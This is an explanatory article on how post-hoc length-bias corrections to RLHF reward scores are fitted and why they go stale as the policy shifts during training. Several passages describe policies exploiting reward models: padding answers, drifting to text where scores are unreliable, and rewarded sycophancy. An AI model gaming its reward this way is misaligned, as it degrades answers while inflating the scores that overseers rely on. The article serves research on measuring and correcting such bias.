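# How corrections to reward-model scores go out of date during reinforcement learning

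## What is a reward correction, and why might it stop being right?

A reward correction is an amount subtracted from the score that an automated grader gives a piece of text. It is meant to remove the part of the score that the text earned through a surface feature, most often length. Developers train language models on these scores, so if longer answers score higher merely for being longer, training produces longer answers. Subtracting this bonus requires no new human labels and no changes to the grader. But the estimate of the bonus usually comes from text the model wrote before training, and it may become inaccurate as training changes how the model writes.

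### From comparisons to scores

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually has three steps, which Lambert (2025) describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they optimise the language model by sampling responses and rating them with the reward model. Most of the preferences are comparisons, in which a person reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) point out in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that comparing responses takes less effort than giving each one a number, but provides no precise information about how strong the preference was.

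A reward model turns these comparisons into numbers. It is typically a language model with one extra layer, which outputs a single score r for a prompt and a response. The Bradley-Terry formula, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects scores to choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If two responses have equal scores, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point gap gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a two-point gap gives it 88%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its parameters until the formula assigns high probability to the choices people made. The formula uses only the gap between scores, so adding the same constant to the scores of all responses to a prompt doesn't change the probabilities. The fit also doesn't depend on why a response was preferred. If the preferred responses in the data tend to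 be longer, a score that increases with length fits the data better than one that doesn't depend on length.

### Training against the score

A policy, in this literature, is a language model considered as a source of responses. The reference policy is the model before reinforcement learning, and the current policy is the model at a given step of it. Training tries to maximise

average score − β × KL(current policy ‖ reference policy)

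where the KL divergence measures how far the current policy's output distribution has moved from the reference policy's, and β sets the price of moving. Without this KL penalty, Casper and colleagues note, language models under reinforcement learning often drift into nonsense that scores well.

The objective has a known exact solution. The best policy gives each response its reference probability multiplied by e^(score/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) bases its analysis on this solution. Because the score is in the exponent, a small bonus can have a large effect. At β = 0.02, a value used in one of the paper's experiments, an undeserved bonus of 0.05 makes a response about twelve times more likely relative to an equally good one without the bonus. Real runs stop short of the exact solution, so this figure shows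 in which direction and how strongly the objective pushes the policy, but doesn't predict where a run will end up.

Four procedures come up repeatedly:

- PPO (proximal policy optimisation) samples responses from the current policy, scores them, and shifts the policy in small, bounded steps towards those that scored better than expected.
- GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) does much the same, but samples several responses to each prompt and judges each against the group's average.
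- DPO (direct preference optimisation) adjusts the policy directly on pairs of better and worse responses, with no reward model in the training loop.
- Best-of-n involves no training: the policy writes n responses and the user keeps the one with the highest score.

### Length bias

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) includes examples of a model's answers before and after PPO. In one, the model explains why adults don't roll off the bed. Before training, it said in 29 words that adults have developed muscle memory that keeps them still. After training, its answer was about 175 words long. It kept the muscle explanation and added that moving in one's sleep is uncomfortable, a fall might hurt, some people choose to stay in one position, and certain medical conditions cause movement that medication could reduce. It concluded that the reason was "choice and comfort", which fits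 poorly with the muscle explanation it began with.

In another pair from the same collection, the longer answer was also the right one. Asked what a strong magnet will separate, the starting model picked paper cups and plastic cups. The trained model picked iron nails and aluminium nails, then wrote another paragraph. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that length may be a legitimate thing to optimise where it adds information, which makes the length bonus awkward to remove. A good correction has to remove the credit for the extra paragraph without removing the credit for the correct answer.

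"A Long Way to Go" reports that length could account for much of RLHF's apparent gain. PPO lengthened answers on all three datasets tested, most of all on WebGPT, a set of open-ended questions, where the average rose from 100 to 230 tokens (word fragments). Among answers of similar length, 2% of the improvement in score remained on WebGPT, 27% on a dialogue set called RLCD, and 53% on technical questions from Stack Exchange. A second experiment replaced the reward model with a formula based only on how close a response came to a target length. Simulated judges preferred the resulting model to the starting model 56% of the time on WebGPT, compared with 58% for PPO with the reward model. On RLCD the figures were 64% and 63%.

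A length bias in the judges, which the authors concede is possible, does not fully explain this result. Taking the longest of eight samples from the starting model produced longer answers than the length-only training did on both datasets, but won only 48% and 52% of comparisons. The length-only training therefore changed more than word count. The authors suspect the KL penalty, which discourages repetitive filler and may push the policy towards more descriptive writing. The safest reading is that, in 2023 and on 7-billion-parameter models, a learned reward model added little beyond what a crude length target could achieve.

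The length bias was also much stronger in the scores than in the labels. On WebGPT, labelers preferred the longer answer in only 55.7% of comparisons. But among eight responses to the same prompt, the reward model's scores had an average correlation of 0.72 with length.

Later work shows that length bias can go in either direction. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had an incorrect answer, a concise correct answer averaging 171 words and a padded correct answer averaging 477. A reward model without length bias would choose the correct answer over the incorrect one equally often in either version, but none of the five did. An older model chose the correct answer far more often when it was padded. Several newer models, trained on data curated to remove the preference for long answers, scored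 the padded version lower, and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Subtracting a length penalty from the scores of such a model will make them worse.

Length is the best-studied of these features. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) also covers paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text, each measured by a simple count.

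### Subtracting the bonus

Some remedies work inside the reward model. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) lists several, among them ODIN, which trains separate quality and length signals and throws the length signal away before optimising the policy. A post-hoc correction leaves the reward model as it is and adjusts the scores after they come out. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, start from the assumption that a score splits into two parts:

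score = quality + b(c)

Here c is a measurable feature of the response, such as its length in characters, and b is the bias function, the part of the score that depends only on c. The remainder is called "quality", though it also includes any other mistakes the reward model makes.

The correction subtracts an estimate of b(c) from each score. In the simplest version, b is a straight line, and the correction has one coefficient, the score per character. Huang and colleagues used 0.001 per character as a baseline in their experiments. The two invented responses below show what that coefficient does and what happens if the true bonus is smaller than the estimate.

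| | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|
| Length in characters | 200 | 1,000 |
| Score from the reward model | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| Corrected at 0.001 per character | 1.2 − 0.2 = 1.0 | 1.7 − 1.0 = 0.7 |
| Corrected at 0.0004 per character | 1.2 − 0.08 = 1.12 | 1.7 − 0.4 = 1.3 |

Without a correction, the long answer scores half a point higher, and the Bradley-Terry formula gives it a 62% chance of winning the comparison. Subtracting 0.001 per character puts it 0.3 points behind and lowers that chance to 43%. This is right if the true bonus is 0.001, because the long answer then led only because of its length. But if the true bonus is 0.0004, the long answer should still score higher, and the correction has wrongly put it behind. During training, this error would repeat at every update and push the policy towards answers that are too short.

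The correction therefore depends heavily on the coefficient. A developer can pick it by hand or estimate it from how the score changes with length in a calibration sample, which is a batch of scored responses. Huang and colleagues estimated it for their own method, and in each of their experiments they calibrated on the same responses whose scores they then corrected. For their training experiment, they sampled five responses to each of about 60,000 prompts in advance, corrected the scores, chose a best and a worst response per prompt, and ran DPO on the pairs. They never applied the correction to anything the policy wrote later. In PPO and GRPO, by contrast, the current policy writes new responses at every step, and the correction has to work on each new batch.

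### What can change once training starts

In statistics, covariate shift means that the inputs change while the relation between input and output stays the same. For example, a straight line fitted to the heights of children between five and twelve will predict that a forty-year-old is far too tall. The relation between age and height hasn't changed, but the line is only accurate for the ages used to fit it.

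The same can happen to a correction when the responses change. On WebGPT and Stack Exchange, Singhal and colleagues found little overlap between response lengths before and after PPO. A length coefficient estimated on the reference policy's answers would then be applied mostly to lengths that were rare or absent in the data used to estimate it, which is harmless only if the bias is linear in length. Those runs used no correction, however, and with one the lengths might well shift less, or in the other direction. When Lamparth and colleagues subtracted a fixed length penalty during GRPO, responses got shorter as intended, but the policy also began to express more confidence, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell. A correction based only on length cannot account for changes like these.

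The relation between length and quality can change too. Before training, a longer answer may be longer because it says more. After a few hundred steps of reward for length, the extra words may be closer to the padding in the answer about the bed. An estimate of the coefficient can easily include some of the real link between length and quality along with the bonus, so the estimate changes when that link changes, even if the bias function stays the same. Lamparth and colleagues state formally that the measured reliance of a reward on a feature depends on the reward, the features and the distribution of responses together, so the same reward model yields a different value on a different distribution.

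A correction may also stop being right when the reward model scores unfamiliar text. The model's parameters stay fixed, but its scores are only trustworthy on text resembling its training data. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, reported that agents learn to exploit reward models that aren't updated. In an example from Atari games, the predicted score kept climbing while the real one collapsed. For language models, Casper and colleagues observe that a reward model is typically inaccurate away from its training distribution, "which is precisely where the policy will learn to go". *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) gives the same warning about scores during online training. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats all overoptimisation, where higher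 scores stop meaning better answers, as a case of distribution shift. A correction based only on length cannot remove errors on unfamiliar text that are unrelated to length.

A single run can mix all of these, and they call for different repairs. Refitting re-estimates the correction on responses from the current policy and leaves the reward model unchanged. It can adjust for a change in the responses, and perhaps for a change in how length relates to quality, though it may then remove score that reflects real quality along with the length bonus. If the reward model's scores are unreliable on unfamiliar text, retraining is likely the better repair. It updates the reward model's parameters and usually requires new human labels.

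There is little direct evidence on any of this. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on reducing such biases and found none that reported enough to show it had removed a bias without moving it elsewhere or overcorrecting. When PPO or GRPO trains against a corrected score, it remains unclear how quickly a frozen correction, one fitted once and left unchanged through training, loses accuracy as the policy changes, and whether updating it during training helps.

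## How is a correction fitted, and what does it assume?

Developers estimate the bias function b(c) by calculating the typical score at each length from many scored responses. Subtracting that typical score from a response's score shows how much better or worse it scored than others of its length. The methods differ mainly in how they calculate the typical score.

The table applies four of them to five invented responses.

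| Response | Characters | Score | Fixed penalty | Fitted line | Local average | LOWESS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 1.0 | 0.80 | −0.18 | −0.30 | −0.07 |
| B | 400 | 1.6 | 1.20 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| C | 600 | 1.7 | 1.10 | 0.00 | −0.13 | −0.11 |
| D | 800 | 2.2 | 1.40 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| E | 1,000 | 2.0 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.10 | −0.12 |

The fixed penalty doesn't subtract an average, so its scores are on a different scale, but only the gaps between scores matter. Before correction, the ranking is almost the order of length. All four corrections keep D at the top and move B up to second. A, the shortest response, ends up anywhere from third to last, depending on the correction.

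### Straight lines

The fixed penalty in the table is the baseline introduced above, 0.001 per character. Huang and colleagues took that coefficient from previous work and applied it to every reward model. It is easy to apply because it requires no fitting, but reward models score on different scales, so the same coefficient can be far too large for one and negligible for another.

A fitted line takes its slope from the data. In the example, the average length is 600 characters, the average score is 1.7, and the least-squares line through the five points rises by 0.0013 per character. The line predicts a score of 1.18 for response A, which scored 1.0, so its corrected score is −0.18. The fixed penalty of 0.001 per character leaves 0.0003 per character uncorrected in this sample.

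*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) fits a line of this kind when evaluating trained models. It first expresses each response's score and length relative to the reference policy's average and spread on the same prompt. It then regresses score on length across all of one trained model's outputs, subtracts the length term, and converts the result back to the original scale. By construction, the corrected scores have no linear correlation with length, but this is guaranteed only for the outputs used in the regression. The method fits a new slope for another model, or for the same model after more training.

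Either kind of line assumes that every extra character earns the same bonus, whether it is the hundredth or the five-thousandth. Zhao, Cai and colleagues object in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* that some earlier methods reduce length bias without describing its form.

### Averaging over similar lengths

Local averaging drops the straight line. For each response, it takes the mean score of all responses within some distance d of its length. The corrected gap between two responses is then

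corrected gap = score gap − (mean score near the first length − mean score near the second length)

In the example, d is 250 characters, so each response's neighbourhood contains the response itself and any response 200 characters away. C's neighbourhood contains B, C and D. Their mean score is 1.83, so C's corrected score is 1.7 − 1.83 = −0.13.

If the distance d is too large, the neighbourhood mixes lengths with different bonuses, and if it is too small, there are too few responses to average. Huang and colleagues set d to a quarter of the average length gap between paired responses, a choice they describe as intuitive. If a neighbourhood held fewer than ten responses, they left the pair uncorrected.

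Averages are also inaccurate at the ends of the length range. Response A has only one neighbour, B, which is longer and scores higher. The average of the two is 1.3, which is too high for a 200-character response if longer responses usually score more, so the correction subtracts too much from A's score. At the long end, the neighbours are all shorter, so their average is usually too low and the longest responses keep part of their length bonus. Training a policy on a length-biased score moves its responses towards this end of the range.

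### Locally weighted regression

LOWESS (robust locally weighted regression) fits a separate small line around each length. For one response it works as follows:

1. Take the nearest fraction f of the calibration sample, measured by length. This fraction is the bandwidth.
2. Weight each of those responses by (1 − (distance / largest distance)³)³. The weight is 1 at the same length, 0.67 halfway to the farthest response, and 0 at the farthest.
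3. Fit a straight line to the weighted points and read off its value at the response's length.
4. Subtract that value from the score.

For response C, with f = 1, the farthest responses are A and E, 400 characters away, so they get zero weight. B and D are half as far away and get 0.67. Since B and D lie symmetrically around C, the line's value at C is the weighted average, (0.67 × 1.6 + 1.7 + 0.67 × 2.2) / 2.34 = 1.81, and C's corrected score is −0.11. The local line has an advantage over averaging at the ends. A's neighbours are all longer, so averaging would predict 1.3 for A, but the line slopes upwards, which lowers the prediction to 1.07.

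The robustness iterations then reduce the influence of outliers. After the first pass, the algorithm computes each residual, the distance between a score and the fitted curve, and finds the median of their sizes. It multiplies each response's weight by (1 − u²)², where u is its residual divided by six times that median, and refits. Responses more than six medians from the curve get no weight. The table shows the example's values after the first pass, where the median is about 0.117. D, the largest outlier, keeps 80% of its weight, and a response more than 0.70 from the curve would lose all of it. This helps preserve credit for quality, because an unusually good response pulls the curve up less and so loses less of its own score.

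Huang and colleagues used three robustness iterations throughout, with a bandwidth of f = 1/3 for their large samples and f = 0.9 for a smaller one. They ran the implementation in statsmodels, a Python library whose documented default is f = 2/3, so anyone reproducing the work has to set the bandwidth explicitly. The bandwidth had little effect on the average gain on a benchmark of reward models, which stayed between about 2.7 and 3.0 points from f = 0.1 to f = 1. However, the loss for the worst-affected reward model shrank from 2.5 points to 1.0 as the bandwidth widened.

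### The assumptions behind the fit

All the fitted corrections estimate the average score at a given length. If a score is quality plus b(c), that average has two parts:

average score at length c = average quality at length c + b(c)

The average reward at a given length includes both the average true quality of responses of that length and the length bias, so subtracting it removes both. The correction isolates the bias only if average true quality is the same at every length, so that it cancels when one compares two responses. Huang and colleagues call this the independence assumption. They also assume density, meaning that there are enough responses near every length in the range, and Lipschitz continuity, meaning that the bias changes slowly with length. Responses of similar length then get similar bonuses, which makes it reasonable to fit a local average or line.

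The independence assumption is the hardest to defend. The paper acknowledges that it may fail for particular kinds of prompt, such as a set in which every prompt asks for the most concise answer possible. It also fails on RewardBench, the paper's main benchmark, where always choosing the shorter response is right 60% of the time. On Chat Hard, the benchmark's hardest subset, that rule is right 90% of the time.

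To allow for this, they multiply the estimated bias by a calibration constant γ before subtracting it. Setting γ = 1 subtracts the whole estimate. A smaller value preserves some preference for length, and a larger one introduces a preference for brevity. On RewardBench, the average gain was highest at γ = 1.4, at 3.14 points compared with 2.93 at γ = 1. Choosing γ well requires knowing how quality relates to length, which cannot be determined from the scores alone. Where correctness can be checked automatically, one could instead fit the length bonus separately for correct and incorrect responses.

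In mathematics, correcting for length can make a reward model less accurate. *CoLD* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) applied two corrections, local averaging and locally weighted regression, to a reward model that scores individual steps of a solution. With either correction, the model chose less accurately among 16 solutions than it did with none. On one set of competition problems, accuracy fell from 44.8% to 40.4% and 39.0% respectively. The paper notes that very short steps often fail to convey valid reasoning, so length and correctness may be linked in mathematics, but it doesn't test whether that link caused the drop.

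Reinforcement learning can break two of the three assumptions. It can break density by moving responses to lengths that were rare in the calibration sample, and independence by making longer responses contain more padding. Slow variation is less likely to fail because the bias b(c) is a property of the reward model, which stays fixed. However, the calibration sample can only show that the bias varies slowly at the lengths it contains.

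### Results on fixed sets of responses

RewardBench has 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. A reward model's score is its average accuracy at picking the better response across four subsets: Chat, Chat Hard, Safety and Reasoning. Huang and colleagues corrected 33 Bradley-Terry reward models from the public leaderboard, using the same settings for each. The fixed penalty raised the average score by 2.18 points, local averaging by 2.29 and LOWESS by 2.93. LOWESS lowered the scores of five models, by about a point at most.

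The paper's headline gain of 3.11 comes from applying LOWESS to scores that already had the fixed penalty subtracted. In theory, subtracting the penalty first should make no difference, because taking 0.001 per character off every score lowers the slope of each local line by exactly that amount and leaves the residuals, which are the corrected scores, unchanged. The extra 0.18 points over LOWESS alone probably come from an implementation detail, so 2.93 is the safer figure for the method.

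The 60% figure also matters for interpreting these gains, because on a benchmark where the shorter response is usually right, a correction can raise scores by penalising length even if the reward model had no bias. The correction also seems to respond to bias, since it improved strongly biased reward models more. On Chat Hard, the correlation between a reward model's length preference and its improvement was 0.76.

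A second experiment used reward models to rank 184 language models by their answers to the 805 instructions in AlpacaEval. It compared these rankings with those from AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 judges the answers and a regression adjusts for length, and Chatbot Arena, in which people vote between anonymous models. For each of the eight reward models in the main results, LOWESS brought the ranking closer to AlpacaEval 2's. It also made the rankings harder to game by asking a model to be brief or verbose.

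Results were less consistent on the August 2024 Chatbot Arena ranking, which uses unadjusted human votes. LOWESS improved the rank correlation for six of the eight reward models but lowered it for the other two, from 0.905 to 0.882 and from 0.868 to 0.822. Chatbot Arena voters may have a length bias, so a lower correlation doesn't necessarily mean the correction made the scores worse. But AlpacaEval 2 already discounts length, which makes it a favourable test for a length correction.

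### Results in training

For their DPO experiment, Huang and colleagues paired two policies, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it, with two reward models, FsfairX and GRM. The table gives the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, with the average number of characters per response in brackets.

| Policy and reward model | Before DPO | Uncorrected score | Fixed penalty | LOWESS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
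| Llama, FsfairX | 23.9% (1,967) | 41.8% (2,404) | 50.0% (1,989) | 51.4% (1,867) |
| Llama, GRM | 23.9% (1,967) | 41.0% (2,438) | 48.4% (1,996) | 50.5% (1,858) |
| Gemma, FsfairX | 47.0% (1,521) | 62.8% (2,365) | 67.5% (1,491) | 69.5% (1,798) |
| Gemma, GRM | 47.0% (1,521) | 63.2% (2,106) | 66.3% (1,426) | 70.5% (1,780) |

LOWESS beat the uncorrected score by about 7 to 10 points, but in three of the four pairings it beat the fixed penalty by only one or two. Both corrections held response length down. The penalty left Gemma's responses slightly shorter than before training, while LOWESS let them grow by about 18%.

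Average performance on eight standard benchmarks fell after DPO in every condition, but it fell less with a correction. In the worst case, Gemma with GRM, the average dropped from 63.7 to 55.3 with the uncorrected reward score and to 58.3 with LOWESS.

These results are good evidence that a correction can clean up a fixed set of preference data. They are weak evidence that a correction would work throughout reinforcement learning, because each one was fitted to the same responses it corrected: 5,970 on RewardBench, about 150,000 on AlpacaEval and about 300,000 for DPO. On RewardBench, LOWESS cut the average size of the rank correlation between score and length from 0.29 to 0.02. A flexible curve will do this to almost any data it is fitted to, so the low correlation doesn't show that the same curve would work on new responses.

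LOWESS still gave stable improvements on smaller samples, from 1% to 50% of RewardBench, but the correction was again fitted to the same responses it corrected. Fitting it on half of the responses and correcting the other half would have been a stricter test, though both halves would still have come from the same distribution.

The DPO experiment was a single offline round, so drift could not affect its results. A second round of training, using new responses sampled from the trained Gemma and scored with the old correction, would have tested whether the curve still fitted the model's longer responses. Lamparth and colleagues later tested the same LOWESS correction under best-of-n selection, with mixed results.

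### The same penalty on different responses

Huang and colleagues' experiments come closest to testing transfer with the fixed penalty, which was not fitted to the data being corrected. It worked almost as well as local averaging on RewardBench but was less dependable on AlpacaEval. For the reward model internlm2-7b-reward, the penalty lowered the rank correlation with AlpacaEval 2 from 0.893 to 0.718, whereas LOWESS raised it to 0.925. For Eurus-RM-7b, the penalty had almost no effect.

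The paper offers two explanations. The first is that reward models have different scales, which probably accounts for the Eurus result, because a penalty of 0.001 per character hardly matters if scores are widely spread. The second is that length gaps differ between datasets. On RewardBench, 60% of pairs differ by less than 600 characters, but on AlpacaEval fewer than 40% do. If the coefficient is wrong, the error in the corrected scores grows with the length gap. Suppose the true bonus is 0.0005 per character and the penalty subtracts 0.001. For two responses 300 characters apart, the error is 0.15 points, which would change few comparisons. At a gap of 1,500 characters, it is 0.75 points, which is enough to reverse many.

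So a coefficient that is harmless on one set of responses can do damage on another, even if the reward model hasn't changed. A policy in training could create the same problem by starting to write responses that differ more in length. The evidence is suggestive at best, because the two benchmarks also differ in their prompts, the models that wrote the responses, and what counts as success, and no experiment varied the length gaps alone.

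### Outside the fitted range

Suppose that after some training the policy writes a new response, F, of 2,000 characters, twice as long as anything in the invented sample. F scores 2.6, and response E scored 2.0. Whether F should still rank above E depends on the bonus for the extra 1,000 characters. The sample contains no information about that bonus, but each method still produces a value for it.

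| Method | Extra amount subtracted from F | F's lead over E |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | 1.0 | −0.4 |
| Fitted line | 1.3 | −0.7 |
| Local averaging, pair left uncorrected | 0 | 0.6 |
| LOWESS, last value held constant | 0 | 0.6 |
| LOWESS, refitted at 2,000 characters | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| LOWESS, last local line extended | 0.7 | −0.1 |

A fitted line still produces corrections outside the range of its data, with no sign that they are extrapolated. If the bonus levels off beyond 1,000 characters, the line subtracts more and more from the scores of long responses for a bonus they never received. Local averaging has no neighbours to average there. Huang and colleagues left a pair uncorrected when neighbours were scarce, which is reasonable when one only needs to choose between two responses. But PPO and GRPO need a score for each response, and mixing corrected and uncorrected scores can distort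 training. After correction, the scores in the example lie between about −0.3 and 0.2, so an uncorrected 2.6 would look like an outstanding response, and training would strongly reinforce it.

LOWESS needs an explicit rule for lengths outside the sample, and the three in the table favor different responses. Holding the last value constant removes no further bonus beyond the edge of the sample. If the reward model still rewards length there, the policy can gain all of that extra reward by writing responses longer than any in the sample. Refitting at the new length, which statsmodels allows through an optional setting, extends a line fitted to the longest responses available, so the result depends heavily on a few points and on the bandwidth. Huang and colleagues did not need a rule because every response they corrected was also in the fit.

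Zheng and colleagues combine the two approaches in their method for mathematical steps. They train a neural network to estimate the bias, but keep a linear length penalty as a safeguard because the network's estimates can become unstable on unusually long steps. The penalty still lowers scores more for longer steps, although its size is a guess.

### Adding formatting

The same methods work for any feature that can be counted. Huang and colleagues corrected for the number of markdown elements (headers, lists and bold text) instead of length. This raised RewardBench scores by an average of 1.86 points with LOWESS and 1.81 with local averaging, less than the 2.93 points gained by correcting for length with LOWESS.

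A joint correction for length and markdown gained only 2.58 points, although it might be expected to do better than correcting for either alone. The method rescales both features to a common spread and measures how similar two responses are by their straight-line distance across both. The paper suggests two reasons for the shortfall. Longer responses may also contain more markdown, and the method doesn't separate the two effects. The distance measure also weights both features equally, even if the reward model doesn't.

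Thinner data may also contribute. Dividing the 5,970 RewardBench responses into ten length bands leaves about 600 per band on average. Splitting each band into ten levels of markdown leaves about 60 per cell, and adding a third feature with ten levels leaves about six, which is below the ten-neighbour minimum for local averaging. LOWESS always uses a fraction f of the sample, so with more features it has to include more distant responses, and the fit becomes much less local. If responses were spread evenly, the nearest 10% would span about 10% of the range for one feature, 32% of each range for two, and 46% for three.

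Real responses are also spread unevenly across combinations of features. If a policy uses headers mainly in long answers, a sample of its responses probably contains few short ones with many headers. Training may then teach the policy to put headers on everything, while response lengths and header counts each stay within their earlier ranges. A joint correction would have almost no data on the short responses that now have many headers. Fitting one curve per feature and adding the curves together needs far less data, but it assumes that a header earns the same bonus in a short response as in a long one.

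## Why does the right coefficient change as the policy changes?

A linear correction subtracts a regression slope, and a regression slope depends on the responses as well as on the reward model:

fitted slope = covariance of length and score / variance of length

Both quantities are averages over the calibration sample. If the policy starts writing different responses, the slope can change even though the reward model would still give every old response its old score. But Lamparth and colleagues note that if the score is exactly linear in the regression's features, the fit gives the same coefficients on any sample, so a frozen correction stays accurate however far the policy moves. Reward models are neural networks that read the whole text, so their scores are unlikely to be that simple.

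Here, the right coefficient for a policy is the slope of the line that best fits the bias function on that policy's own responses. Subtracting this line from the reward-model score removes as much of the length bonus as a straight line can and keeps the credit for quality.

### A straight line through a curved bias

The simplest cause of drift is a bias function that isn't straight. The numbers in this example are illustrative. The reference policy's response lengths follow a normal distribution with a mean of 300 tokens and a standard deviation of 100. Two reward models have different length biases:

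bias A = 0.01L − 0.00001L²

bias B = −0.002L + 0.00001L²

Bias A rises steeply for short responses, then flattens and peaks at 500 tokens. Bias B falls slightly up to 100 tokens, then rises ever more steeply. When lengths are normally distributed, the line that best fits a bias of the form aL + cL² has slope a + 2c × (mean length), which is the slope of the curve at the mean length.

| Mean length of responses | Right coefficient for A | Right coefficient for B |
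|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| 350 | 0.003 | 0.005 |
| 400 | 0.002 | 0.006 |
| 500 | 0 | 0.008 |

On the reference policy's responses, both reward models need a coefficient of 0.004, so a developer can't tell them apart by the coefficient alone. If training moves the mean length to 400 tokens, a frozen coefficient of 0.004 subtracts twice the right amount for A and two-thirds of the right amount for B. Real response lengths are often skewed, with a long tail of very long answers. The slope then also depends on the skew, so the right coefficient can change even if the mean doesn't.

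Measured biases can bend the way A does. Zhao and colleagues trained a small network to predict a reward model's score from response length alone. Below 100 tokens, the score rose almost in proportion to length. Beyond 100 tokens, the curve was flatter, and in some cases it sloped slightly downwards. A linear correction fitted mostly to short responses would therefore penalise longer ones too heavily. Training can push responses well past 100 tokens. After DPO with the uncorrected reward models, answers to AlpacaEval's instructions averaged 254 tokens for one model and 267 for the other.

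Like the other fitted curves, this one includes any real link between length and quality, and the paper acknowledges that people often have good reason to prefer a more detailed answer. One also can't read a coefficient off the curve, because the network learns by maximising its correlation with the scores, which determines the curve's shape but not its scale.

A different calibration sample can reverse the sign of the coefficient. Lamparth and colleagues simulated a score with a linear and a quadratic term in one standardised feature. They kept the reward model and the reference policy fixed and moved only the mean of the sample used for the fit. With the mean at zero, the estimated coefficient was 1.0. With the mean 1.5 standard deviations lower, it was −1.4, so the correction rewarded the feature instead of penalising it. True reward at the optimum fell by 0.10 in the first case and rose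 by 0.14 in the second, because the feature happened to correlate with real quality. Their regression has no intercept, which affects the exact figures, but a regression with one would also reverse the sign, giving −2.0 on the shifted sample.

### How far the error moves the policy

How much damage a wrong coefficient does depends on how strongly training acts on it. In symbols, the best policy under the KL penalty, described earlier, is

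best policy(y) = reference policy(y) × e^(R(y)/β) / Z

Here R(y) is the reward of response y after any correction, and Z is the rescaling constant. To see why this policy is the best one, solve the formula for R(y) and substitute the result into the objective. The objective becomes

β log Z − β × KL(current policy ‖ best policy)

The first term doesn't depend on the current policy. The second is never positive, and is zero only when the current policy equals the best one. The same formula works for any reward. *DRPO* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies it to a reward for short answers. It weights each of a model's correct answers to a mathematics problem by e^(length reward/β), which favours the shorter ones.

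Now add real quality to the example. Suppose each extra token adds 0.001 of true quality, and suppose the calibration removed only bias, so that the frozen coefficient is 0.004. (An ordinary regression on these scores would return 0.005 and remove the quality gain as well. Leaving that problem aside isolates the effect of the curve.) After the correction, apart from a constant, the remaining bias is

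A: −0.00001 × (L − 300)²

B: +0.00001 × (L − 300)²

The corrected score now includes a penalty (for A) or a bonus (for B) for moving away from 300 tokens in either direction. The quality gain pushes the policy towards longer answers in both cases, and the leftover bias makes the increase smaller for A and larger for B. With a perfect correction, which subtracts the whole curve, mean length rises by 10/β tokens. With the frozen line, it rises by (10/β) / (1 + 0.2/β) for A and (10/β) / (1 − 0.2/β) for B.

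| β | Perfect correction | Frozen line, bias A | Frozen line, bias B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | +25 tokens | +17 tokens | +50 tokens |
| 0.25 | +40 tokens | +22 tokens | +200 tokens |
| 0.1 | +100 tokens | +33 tokens | no finite optimum |

So identical corrections, fitted to the same responses, can have opposite errors. The frozen line penalises length too much with A and too little with B, so the policy writes less than it should with A and more than it should with B. At β = 0.4, the policy's average reward for an extra token should be 0.001, but it is about 0.0007 with A and 0.002 with B. A developer can't guard against this by rounding the coefficient up, because that would make A's error worse.

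The gap also grows as β falls. For B, the optimum disappears at β = 0.2 or below, because the leftover bonus then grows with distance from 300 tokens at least as fast as the KL penalty does. Lamparth and colleagues give the same condition for their quadratic simulation. In practice, developers cap response length, so an optimum exists, but it can be unreasonable. With β = 0.1 and a cap of 1,000 tokens, about nine in ten responses from the optimal policy would be within 30 tokens of the cap. A real run would probably stop well before that, but a correction that was accurate when training began would still push it toward longer answers at every step.

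### Features left out of the fit

Even with a perfectly straight length bias, the coefficient can drift if length goes along with something else that the reward model rewards. A regression on length alone attributes part of the other bonus to length:

fitted length coefficient = length bonus + (other bonus × how much the other feature rises per token)

Suppose a fixed reward model adds 0.002 per token and 0.1 per header. If the reference policy adds one header for every 200 extra tokens, the fitted coefficient is 0.002 + 0.1/200 = 0.0025. After training, the policy might add a header every 50 tokens. Removing both bonuses would then take a coefficient of 0.004, so the frozen correction leaves 0.0015 per token in place. If the policy instead learns to use the same number of headers whatever the answer's length, the right coefficient drops to 0.002 and the frozen correction subtracts too much.

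Counting headers and including them in the regression would fix this example but not the general problem, because a developer can only include features that someone has thought to measure, and some are much harder to count than headers.

Sycophancy is one of these. Lamparth and colleagues collected 14,375 open-ended responses from eight language models to posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Reddit users had judged the writer to be at fault in every post. Responses that sided with the writer were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't, after controlling for model and prompt. When the researchers separately asked the models for a one-word verdict, the verdict had no reliable association with length.

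If a reward model gives higher scores for agreement, this link makes the length coefficient too low, because short answers get the extra score more often. If training made the policy agree with everyone, agreement would stop varying with length, and the right coefficient would go up. This is only a prediction from the formula, because the measurements compare finished models and don't follow any of them through training.

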